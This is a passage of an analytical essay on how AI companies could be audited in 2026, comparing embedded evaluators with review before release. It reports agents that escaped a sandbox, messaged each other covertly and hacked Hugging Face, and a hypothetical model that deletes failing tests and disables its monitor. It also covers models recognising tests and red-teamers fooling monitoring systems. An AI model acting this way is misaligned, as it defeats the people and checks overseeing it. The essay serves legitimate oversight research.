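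The signers worked for frontier developers and some smaller laboratories. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signers by the second day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 on 2 August. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence Inc. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed the letter as companies.

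The letter's stated reason, in its opening lines, is that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with hard-to-predict effects on the speed of progress. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, in which its agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the hack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

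Someone could sign this letter and support review before release, auditors inside the company, both or neither. But if companies agree to slow down, each will want evidence that its rivals are slowing down too, and the "governance tools" would presumably have to provide it. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed a way to get that evidence.

### What the chief executives promised in September

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 9 September. A Guardian report, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *We must slow the pace*, quotes him accusing Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. He said he wrote it because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He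 worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would finally seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

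The essay promises "ongoing, employee-like access". In his post announcing it, quoted in The Tribune's *Direction is correct*, Amodei offered "permanent, employee-level access". The second phrase sounds stronger, but both are open to interpretation, since employees of the same company can have very different access. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026), an article comparing the executives' positions, described access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams, which is roughly what METR has now. Anthropic would hire the evaluators but have no editorial control over their findings.

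Altman replied that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", and promised more details soon. This was the only pledge that directly matched Amodei's first step. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also indicated support for embedded evaluators, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026), but this was not a promise to adopt them.

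Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Infobae noted that he did not say what Amodei was right about. Within days Musk made a different proposal, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies let rivals test their models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). This is a form of review before release with competitors as the reviewers, an idea that lab staff had favoured in the 2023 survey.

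Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed working through, and he pointed readers to his proposal for a standards body that would test models before release. He did not offer to let evaluators into Google DeepMind. Infobae described this as a difference in design, with Amodei placing the overseer inside the company and Hassabis placing it outside, under government supervision.

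The two ideas were compatible in practice. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, in talks that began after Hassabis's July essay. On 15 September Politico reported that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, with its licensed assessors for the largest developers. OpenAI was therefore discussing review before release while supporting auditors inside the company, and neither commitment required it to drop anything.

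Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who now advises Anthropic, came closer than any of the executives to comparing the two designs. "Voluntary testing before release was right for 2023. It isn't enough now," he wrote in a post quoted by The Tribune. He wanted governments to require independent verification that companies do their research safely. He objected partly because the tests are voluntary, so his complaint is not an argument against compulsory review before release.

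### Five conditions for embedding evaluators

Six days after Amodei's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five minimum conditions that its signers think companies should meet in keeping these promises. It is the clearest endorsement of embedded auditing by a large group of experts. The signers want all frontier companies to embed outsiders who would assess AI systems, serious incidents, and the companies' training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices.

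1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with one, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. **Several viewpoints.** A company embeds more than one organisation, covering different risks, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
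3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter, and the company can redact their reports only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example with a lawsuit, and their funding has to survive such conclusions.
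5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. They can also talk to relevant staff one to one. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is excepted.

The fifth condition makes "employee-like" much less vague by specifying which employees the signers have in mind. It adds little to Amodei's own terms as Infobae described them. The conditions on several organisations, retaliation and funding go further beyond what the executives had said in public. The first condition could also disqualify some evaluators. NPR reported that Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic announced in mid-September as its first embedded evaluator, also promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses.

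In Larch's case, these terms would let auditors question the engineer who found the flawed grader in February, report their concerns straight to the board and publish an account that the company disliked. But the auditors could not make the team go back to an earlier checkpoint. None of the five conditions gives evaluators power over training or release, or obliges a company to act on what they find. The letter also doesn't set a minimum time for evaluators to stay, although Amodei had promised ongoing access. Companies may pay their evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

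Some of the conditions will be hard to meet together. A company that shows outsiders as much as it shows its senior risk staff has more secrets to protect, so it will want stricter confidentiality agreements, which the third condition is meant to limit. Embedding several organisations at every frontier company would also require many more qualified people than the field has. The signers acknowledge that far more work is necessary. They want such conditions "standardized, codified, and enforced" but don't specify who would enforce them.

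The letter closes by describing embedded evaluation as "a complement to, rather than a replacement for" broader outside oversight, such as greater public transparency and wider access for independent researchers. The second example is close to what the March 2024 letter requested, and Narayanan signed both letters. The embedded evaluation letter doesn't mention review before release. Its wording doesn't rule it out, and many signers may well want it, but the letter can't count as an endorsement of a release check, let alone of a government's power to block a model.

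### Who signed the conditions

More than 100 people signed, all in a personal capacity. Several disagree about how dangerous AI is and in what way. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley have both warned that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, became known for a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Narayanan has argued that AI is better understood as a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, became known for showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

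These five would probably send auditors to look for different things. The letter doesn't rank the risks, which made it easier for them to agree. It calls for several organisations working on a range of "priority risk areas", which could include both runaway agents and discrimination. Other signers include Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency; the psychologist Mitch Prinstein; and Sophia Hatz, of a nuclear disarmament centre in Sweden.

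Of the first 58 people on the list, just over 20 hold university posts and none lists a frontier developer as an employer. At least nine, or about one in six, work for organisations that test AI models. Five of them lead such organisations: Jacob Steinhardt (Transluce), Rayan Krishnan (Vals AI), Micah Hill-Smith (Artificial Analysis), Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence) and Adam Gleave (FAR.AI). Of the other four, two work at Transluce, one at METR and one at SecureBio. Several other people on the list run groups that study audits, write standards or insure AI, including Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

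Many signers have a stake in the practice they recommend. The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group, and NPR identifies its chair as Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance. Embedding more evaluators in AI companies would give the forum's members more work and influence. But some of the conditions would also restrict evaluators, who would have to turn down other significant business from frontier companies, disclose their conflicts of interest and publish their methods.

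A shared minimum also helps evaluators negotiate with AI companies, which Kokotajlo told NPR "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator who refuses a bad contract alone may lose the work to one who accepts it, so all of them gain if they refuse the same terms. Kokotajlo doubts this is enough. He wants the law to require third-party evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

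Another signer, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, had expressed reservations three days before the letter appeared. She told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own, and that they need measurement standards, ways to report failed checks and a duty on companies to fix what is wrong. Without these, she said, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

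At least seven of the signers, including Russell, Steinhardt, Gleave and Chowdhury, had also contributed to *The Singapore Consensus*. In 2025 they called for research to make audits possible, and in 2026 they asked companies to let auditors in. The two positions are compatible, and the 2025 document didn't cover policy, so the difference doesn't show that any of them changed their minds.

The letter somewhat overstates what the companies had offered. It welcomes their calls to embed evaluators and links to posts by Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Nadella. In his post, Hassabis approved of the direction of Amodei's essay and brought up his own standards body, but he did not call for evaluators inside companies.

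### The White House accord

Eleven days after the evaluators' letter, Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. The six were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord's wording on hacking to a series of incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

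There was political pressure too. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland cites a poll, taken before the November elections, in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. Trump had previously called fears of AI doom "a hoax", and his officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. His former AI adviser David Sacks, who attended the White House lunch, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The administration's endorsement of outside auditors was a real change, even though the accord has no legal force and Trump called it only "morally binding".

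Under the accord, each company should set up four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator"
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

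Under the full text of the accord, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Like embedded auditing, this assessment covers training as well as the finished model and doesn't depend on a release. But the accord contains nothing about employee-level access, working inside the company, the length of the assessment or the right to publish. A company could meet its commitment by having an accounting firm inspect its procedures for a week and send the board a confidential report. The accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

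An auditor under the accord also has a narrower task than the evaluators Amodei described, who would report incidents and help judge whether models and training processes are safe. The auditor checks controls that the company designed, and a control can work as intended but still be weak. Suppose Larch's developer required a monitoring program to run during long tasks but had no rule about checking the graders used in training. The auditor would count it as a failure that Larch switched the monitor off in April, but might never examine the February grader, because no control covered it.

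The accord widened the group of companies that had promised some outside scrutiny. Zuckerberg and Huang are not among the five executives credited in the evaluators' letter with calling for embedding. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Microsoft, whose chief executive is one of the five, didn't sign it.

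The signers added dates to their commitments on 3 December. Each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The new commitments still don't specify what the auditors may see.

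### How the statements line up

Statements in the table count as silent on a design if they neither ask for it nor promise it.

| Statement | Auditors inside the company | Review before release |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-harbor letter, March 2024 | Silent | Silent; asks for freedom to test released models |
| *The Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | Silent; supports research on tools for any third-party audit | Silent, for the same reason |
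| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Silent | Silent |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | Endorsed and promised | Not one of his three steps |
| Altman's reply | Endorsed and promised | Silent |
| Musk's statements, September 2026 | Unclear; "Dario is right" | Endorsed, with rival companies as testers |
| Hassabis's reply | No promise | Endorsed through his standards body |
| AI Evaluator Forum, 18 September 2026 | Endorsed, with five conditions | Silent; embedding should "complement" other oversight |
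| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Promises an outside auditor, with no stated access | Silent |

None of these statements clearly endorses both review before release and auditors inside the company, and none rejects either. Several people behind the statements do support both designs. Amodei, for example, included both in his November plan. The signers were mostly responding to recent events or proposals, and nobody asked them to choose between the two.

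## Whether auditors inside a company find what release tests miss

People who want auditors inside AI companies generally assume the auditors would find problems that pre-release tests miss. For a long time almost nobody could check this, because companies rarely gave outsiders enough access. There is now some evidence, starting with OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

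In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to attack practice targets without internet access, but they found ways onto the internet, left each other messages on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems looking for material that would help them pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. That model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

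The break-in happened during an internal evaluation, but the behaviour behind it began in training. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that agents had probed the systems around them increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. Training had then reinforced the probing, much as training with a flawed grader led Larch, the model in the earlier example, to delete failing tests.

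A release review could not have caught this, because OpenAI had no release planned. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a second case from the same week. At least ten weeks after the event, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and had posted them online.

Requiring tests before a company uses a model internally might not have prevented the break-in either, because the agents did the damage during a test. An outside evaluator running the same test on the same model with no better isolation could have caused the same accident.

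Release review has a better chance of catching the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some Sol agents repeated one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. These agents ran with reduced safeguards, unlike the product customers get. A reviewer could still have tested Sol for the tendency behind the incident, which was to cheat when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A reviewer could give a model tasks with no solution and see how far it goes to cheat. But that would not reveal that agents inside OpenAI had been passing messages since May.

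Auditors inside OpenAI would have had about two months to notice the agents' activity, but OpenAI's own staff noticed some of it and didn't stop it. One team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call traced it to the message board but let the evaluation continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, but the people leading that response didn't know about the message board.

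So the people with the most access had much of the evidence and missed its importance. An auditor who worked only on finding such behaviour, and who could talk to each of these teams, might have connected their reports. This is only a guess about one company, because OpenAI found the trends in its training records with monitors it had improved using hindsight.

### Tests that a model recognises

Researchers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, or ask it to tell test records from real ones. With access to the model's internals, they can also look for patterns of activity that accompany such a suspicion and suppress them, a form of "steering", to see whether the model then behaves worse. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research collected results of all these kinds for recent Anthropic models from the company's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models),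 including the UK AISI results in them.

| Model | Misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests | The same, with awareness suppressed | Mentions unprompted that it may be in a test (UK AISI) | Accuracy in telling real use from tests (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 17.5% | 0% | 76% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% | 17% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 21.3% | 68% |

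All three models behaved worse when researchers suppressed their awareness. The rate of bad behavior rose by less than one percentage point for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but more than doubled for Opus 4.6. The largest increase for Opus 4.6 was in cooperation with misuse. For Opus 4.7 it was in unprompted deception, such as making up data, though the rate of deception stayed below 2%. Pan did not think these results were very concerning for current tests.

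She worried more about awareness that a model doesn't put into words. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Steering may not remove this awareness. In one very unrealistic setting, it only reduced the share of cases in which Opus 4.6 showed unspoken awareness from 98% to 62%. The models might therefore behave worse than the table suggests if they were confident they weren't being tested. Pan was also unsure how far to trust the methods for detecting unspoken awareness, which sometimes give conflicting results.

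Signs of awareness were rare, however, in records of real work. Anthropic checked 465 transcripts of Mythos Preview helping its staff with code, about 2,700 turns in all, and found such signs in only seven turns. This is a good reason to want auditors inside a company, because they could read these records, while release reviewers normally see only their own tests. But Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that sampling real interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

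Auditors inside a company may also face a version of the same problem. In August 2026 Transluce reported that models adapt to whoever they think is asking. They tended to give AI lab employees more cautious answers, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Anthropic also warned in its 2026 risk report that models may understand how the company monitors them better than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. That would make the logs of real work less reliable too.

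Conversely, models can mistake a real situation for a simulated one. In two separately reported incidents, Claude agents attacked real targets during cybersecurity evaluations, and sometimes appeared to think the targets were simulated. Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Pan disagrees, at least if a model persistently forms such beliefs against the evidence, because the same tendency could lead it to do something much worse.

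### How much a clean result should count

In July 2026 Pan published an analysis titled "SOTA alignment assessments don't strongly update us against misalignment" (SOTA means "state of the art"). It concludes that when a model does well in the best current assessments, people should become only a little more confident that it is safe.

Whether she is right depends on how often a misaligned model would pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that Larch is secretly misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass their tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that Larch is misaligned to under 3%. If it would pass 80% of the time, because it usually recognises the tests, a pass reduces the chance only to about 17%. Nobody knows how often a misaligned model would actually pass,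 because researchers have no collection of models known to be dangerously deceptive to test.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. He suggested that if a company released a deceptive model because it wrongly believed its checks were sufficient, the system card would look much like this one. He doubted that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, but he based very little of that doubt on the evidence in the card.

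UK AISI built tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI lab, and found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or a preview version of Opus 4.5. The models could not reliably tell the ordinary tasks in these tests from real ones, but the scenarios that mattered for safety remained somewhat recognisable as tests. Later tests of Opus 4.7 also found no sabotage, and the institute warned readers to interpret that result cautiously.

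A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is more optimistic, arguing that if an early AGI system were misaligned enough to cause irreparable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time, "perhaps, but not necessarily, before deployment". Pan could accept this and still think that today's assessments prove little, because a technique can exist without anyone having applied it well. And if detection may come only after a company has started using a model, someone has to keep looking after the release review is over.

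### What release tests have caught

Tests of a finished model are better at showing what it can do. In 2026 Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos from the public because the model was so good at finding unknown flaws in widely used software, but gave selected partners access so that they could repair their systems. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from public use altogether. Amodei, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and released them generally in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

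This is probably the best example of a check before release preventing large-scale harm. It is weaker evidence for outside review because Anthropic made the decision itself. Capability tests can also fail if a model underperforms on purpose, which Anthropic's risk report treats as a real possibility.

Tests from outside can also find bad behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tested models for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that they found them in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. OpenAI then trained its two models to reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

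The discovery of covert actions is more convincing than the fall in them, because a model that misbehaves in a test can misbehave, whatever it believed about the test, while a model that behaves well may have learned to recognise tests. OpenAI acknowledged that this could have affected the results. Evidence of misbehaviour also needs careful interpretation. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that many well-known examples of models lying, sabotaging tasks or blackmailing people come from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke conflict.

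Release reviewers could run most of these tests without being based at the company. They can also attack a product's public safeguards, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5. The evidence that release reviewers miss things is strongest for a company's internal systems, which they don't examine.

### What outsiders found with deeper access

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving. METR ran its own tests and combined the results with public sources.

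METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

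A release test can provide evidence about a model's means and motive, but opportunity depends on how well the company watches its agents, and outsiders can't learn that by examining the model. However, much of METR's information about this monitoring came from the companies themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving its material for publication.

METR researcher David Rein spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, to see whether he could get past the software that monitors such agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming, so METR thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Because a person takes the model's place in such an exercise,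 it doesn't matter whether the model can recognise a test. But a person may know things a model doesn't, or miss tricks that a model would find.

Rein did similar work with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research in the three-week July pilot at OpenAI, which began on the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they could read the monitoring system's instructions and settings and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several gaps in the monitoring and estimated that the system could check only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents whose models matched or exceeded GPT-5.5, the latter according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

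No test of a finished model could have produced that estimate, so the pilot is strong evidence for giving outsiders access to a company's systems and staff. But the work took two people only three weeks, so it provides little evidence about whether outsiders need to stay permanently. A regulator could get much of the benefit by sending in a similar team every few months.

METR's October 2026 review of the section "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in Anthropic's Risk Report allows a more direct comparison, because the same reviewers saw both the public evidence and material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Anthropic had published the report in August and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's best guess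 was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though METR still agreed overall that the risk was low. Anthropic chose what to share, and METR could presumably have read the same examples from its own offices, so this case supports fuller disclosure to outsiders at least as much as it supports placing reviewers inside the company.

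Access to unreleased models can matter in the same way. METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observed that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump at Mythos, but that argument no longer works once internal models are included.

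Deeper access doesn't guarantee that auditors will find the most serious problem. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, until April 2026. METR was assessing Anthropic's agents during part of that time, but it was looking for rogue deployments. Someone testing the filters on the public product would have had no reason to suspect the gap either.

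### Why nobody can yet compare the two designs

These trials cover only a few companies, all of which volunteered. A company that invites outsiders to attack its monitoring may be unusually careful, in which case auditors would find more problems at other companies. But auditors might find fewer problems elsewhere if the company volunteered because it suspected its monitoring was weak and wanted help. The evaluators also chose questions that inside access was likely to help answer, so their success doesn't show how an embedded team would do on questions that release reviewers already handle well, such as whether a model can help make a weapon.

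Nobody has had release reviewers and an embedded team examine the same model separately. A developer could run this comparison by planting several flaws in a training run, such as a faulty grader like Larch's, and a few more in its internal monitoring. The release reviewers would get the finished model, and the embedded team would get the records and access to staff. Both would have the same number of working days, since otherwise the embedded team might find more by spending longer. The developer would then count the flaws each team found and the false alarms each raised.

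Evidence may be easier to get from the team of six that is spending four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If the team also records which findings depended on training records, internal logs or conversations with staff, readers could work out how many a reviewer with only the finished model would have missed.

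## Whether auditors inside a company can stay independent

The main objection to embedded auditing is that auditors who work inside a company depend on it for data, interviews and the chance of a second visit, so they may soften their reports without anyone asking them to. For example, Apollo Research's six staff can study OpenAI's training records only because OpenAI agreed to let them in, and OpenAI may decide not to invite them back.

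### What happened in other industries

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, pollution control and health care, and concluded that calling an audit "third-party" guarantees very little. When a company picks and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may see and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may work the same way as one by the company's own staff.

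The best-known example is Enron, an American energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services. Many people think Andersen let Enron overstate its profits by $1.5 billion because it feared losing such a lucrative client. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies.

Raji and colleagues also cite more systematic evidence than a single scandal. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firms paid them. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and testing stations with more services to sell are more likely to pass cars that break emissions limits. But one study found that selling other services made no difference to the quality of independent experts' reports for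 takeover targets.

Familiarity, as well as money, seems to weaken auditors' independence. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. This is a problem for embedded auditing, whose advantage comes from knowing a company well. Regulators could make auditors rotate, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch, and the evidence that rotation improves audits is mixed.

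AI auditors may have even more room for leniency than these inspectors did. An emissions tester can compare a reading with a legal limit, and nearly all the audit programmes that Raji and colleagues examined have specific standards. But nobody has settled how much cheating by a model during training is too much.

Asma Shora of the University of Cambridge writes in Hindustan Times that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has criticised private auditors for conflicts of interest. Shora agrees that the conflict exists but sees it as a reason for more auditing, with public investment and access that companies can't withdraw.

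Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction are much more hostile to voluntary evaluation. They argue that an evaluator who needs a company's permission to work is its subordinate and can't restrain it. The company can ignore a bad report and use a good one as publicity. They also object that outsiders have to prove a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove it is safe.

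These critics are right that voluntary auditors can't make a company stop. But a law that required audits would need people who know how to do them, and evaluators are learning how through voluntary work. The critics' worry about publicity also depends on whether auditors can publish bad news, which was the subject of long negotiations in autumn 2026.

### Anthropic's first evaluator and the right to publish

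Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, will work through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

This is the arrangement most like Andersen's at Enron, because Faculty's parent company has other business with the company that Faculty will examine. In their letter of 18 September, the evaluators asked companies to avoid such ties. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. Nothing suggests that Faculty would hide a problem, but sceptics would have good reason to discount a favourable report from it.

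In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators editorial independence. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

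Anthropic's distinction between new and trusted firms has a practical purpose, since a new firm may not know which details are sensitive. But it gives the company the most control over new firms, which have the least bargaining power. A new firm that hopes to become a trusted one also has a reason to avoid early disputes with the company.

Companies have secrets worth protecting, but one person told Reuters that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and evidence of risk. For example, the details of how the grader scored Larch's work might help a competitor, and readers would also need them to understand why Larch learned to delete failing tests.

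The best evidence that dependence affects what evaluators write comes from METR and Redwood Research, who investigated the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. After OpenAI's comments, they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got.

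METR and Redwood also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. So evaluators can feel this pressure even when nobody threatens them. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence described the same problem to Reuters, saying that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Still, METR and Redwood published the report even though it was embarrassing for OpenAI.

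### The four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo is assessing four claims and will publish two reports, one on the claim about training and one on the other three. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two can agree on what the assessment will cover. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training.

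Goodfire, by contrast, studies models' internal workings and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report in The Information that Goodfire had turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth over $5 billion. Refusing that much money suggests Goodfire values its independence. Even so, a company that helps a developer train its models is a poor choice to audit that training.

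OpenAI and the assessors have published the most detail about the terms for Apollo and Transluce. The table compares these terms with the access of an employee doing similar work and with AEF-1, the standard and checklist the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
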